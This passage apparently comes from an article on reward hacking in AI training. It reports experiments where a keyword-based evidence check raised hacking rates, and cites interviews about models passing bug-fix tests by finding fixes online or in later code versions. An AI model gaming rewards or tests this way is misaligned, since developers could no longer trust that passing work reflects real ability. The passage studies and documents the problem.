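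- The third added a keyword check for evidence from the image, and the rate went back up to 27.7%. On ambiguous questions it rose from 30.6% to 36.7%.

The extra check made things worse because a model can mention objects without using the image. Larger models exploited the rewards less. The largest exploited the first reward at a rate of 18.3%, but more than half of its responses were still worse than before training. Replacing the keyword check with a vision-language model's judgment reduced reward hacking in the chart task, but the same model also judged the results, which weakens this evidence.

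Companies that build training environments have the same problem. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though newer models hack rewards less. For example, a model that has to fix a bug might find the solution online or look up the fix in a later version of the code, and so pass the tests without solving the bug itself.

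Such gaps are usually easier to close than a learned grader's preference for long answers, because an engineer can delete the later version of the code, whereas correcting the grader takes new examples and another round of training. But someone has to find each gap first, and a founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".
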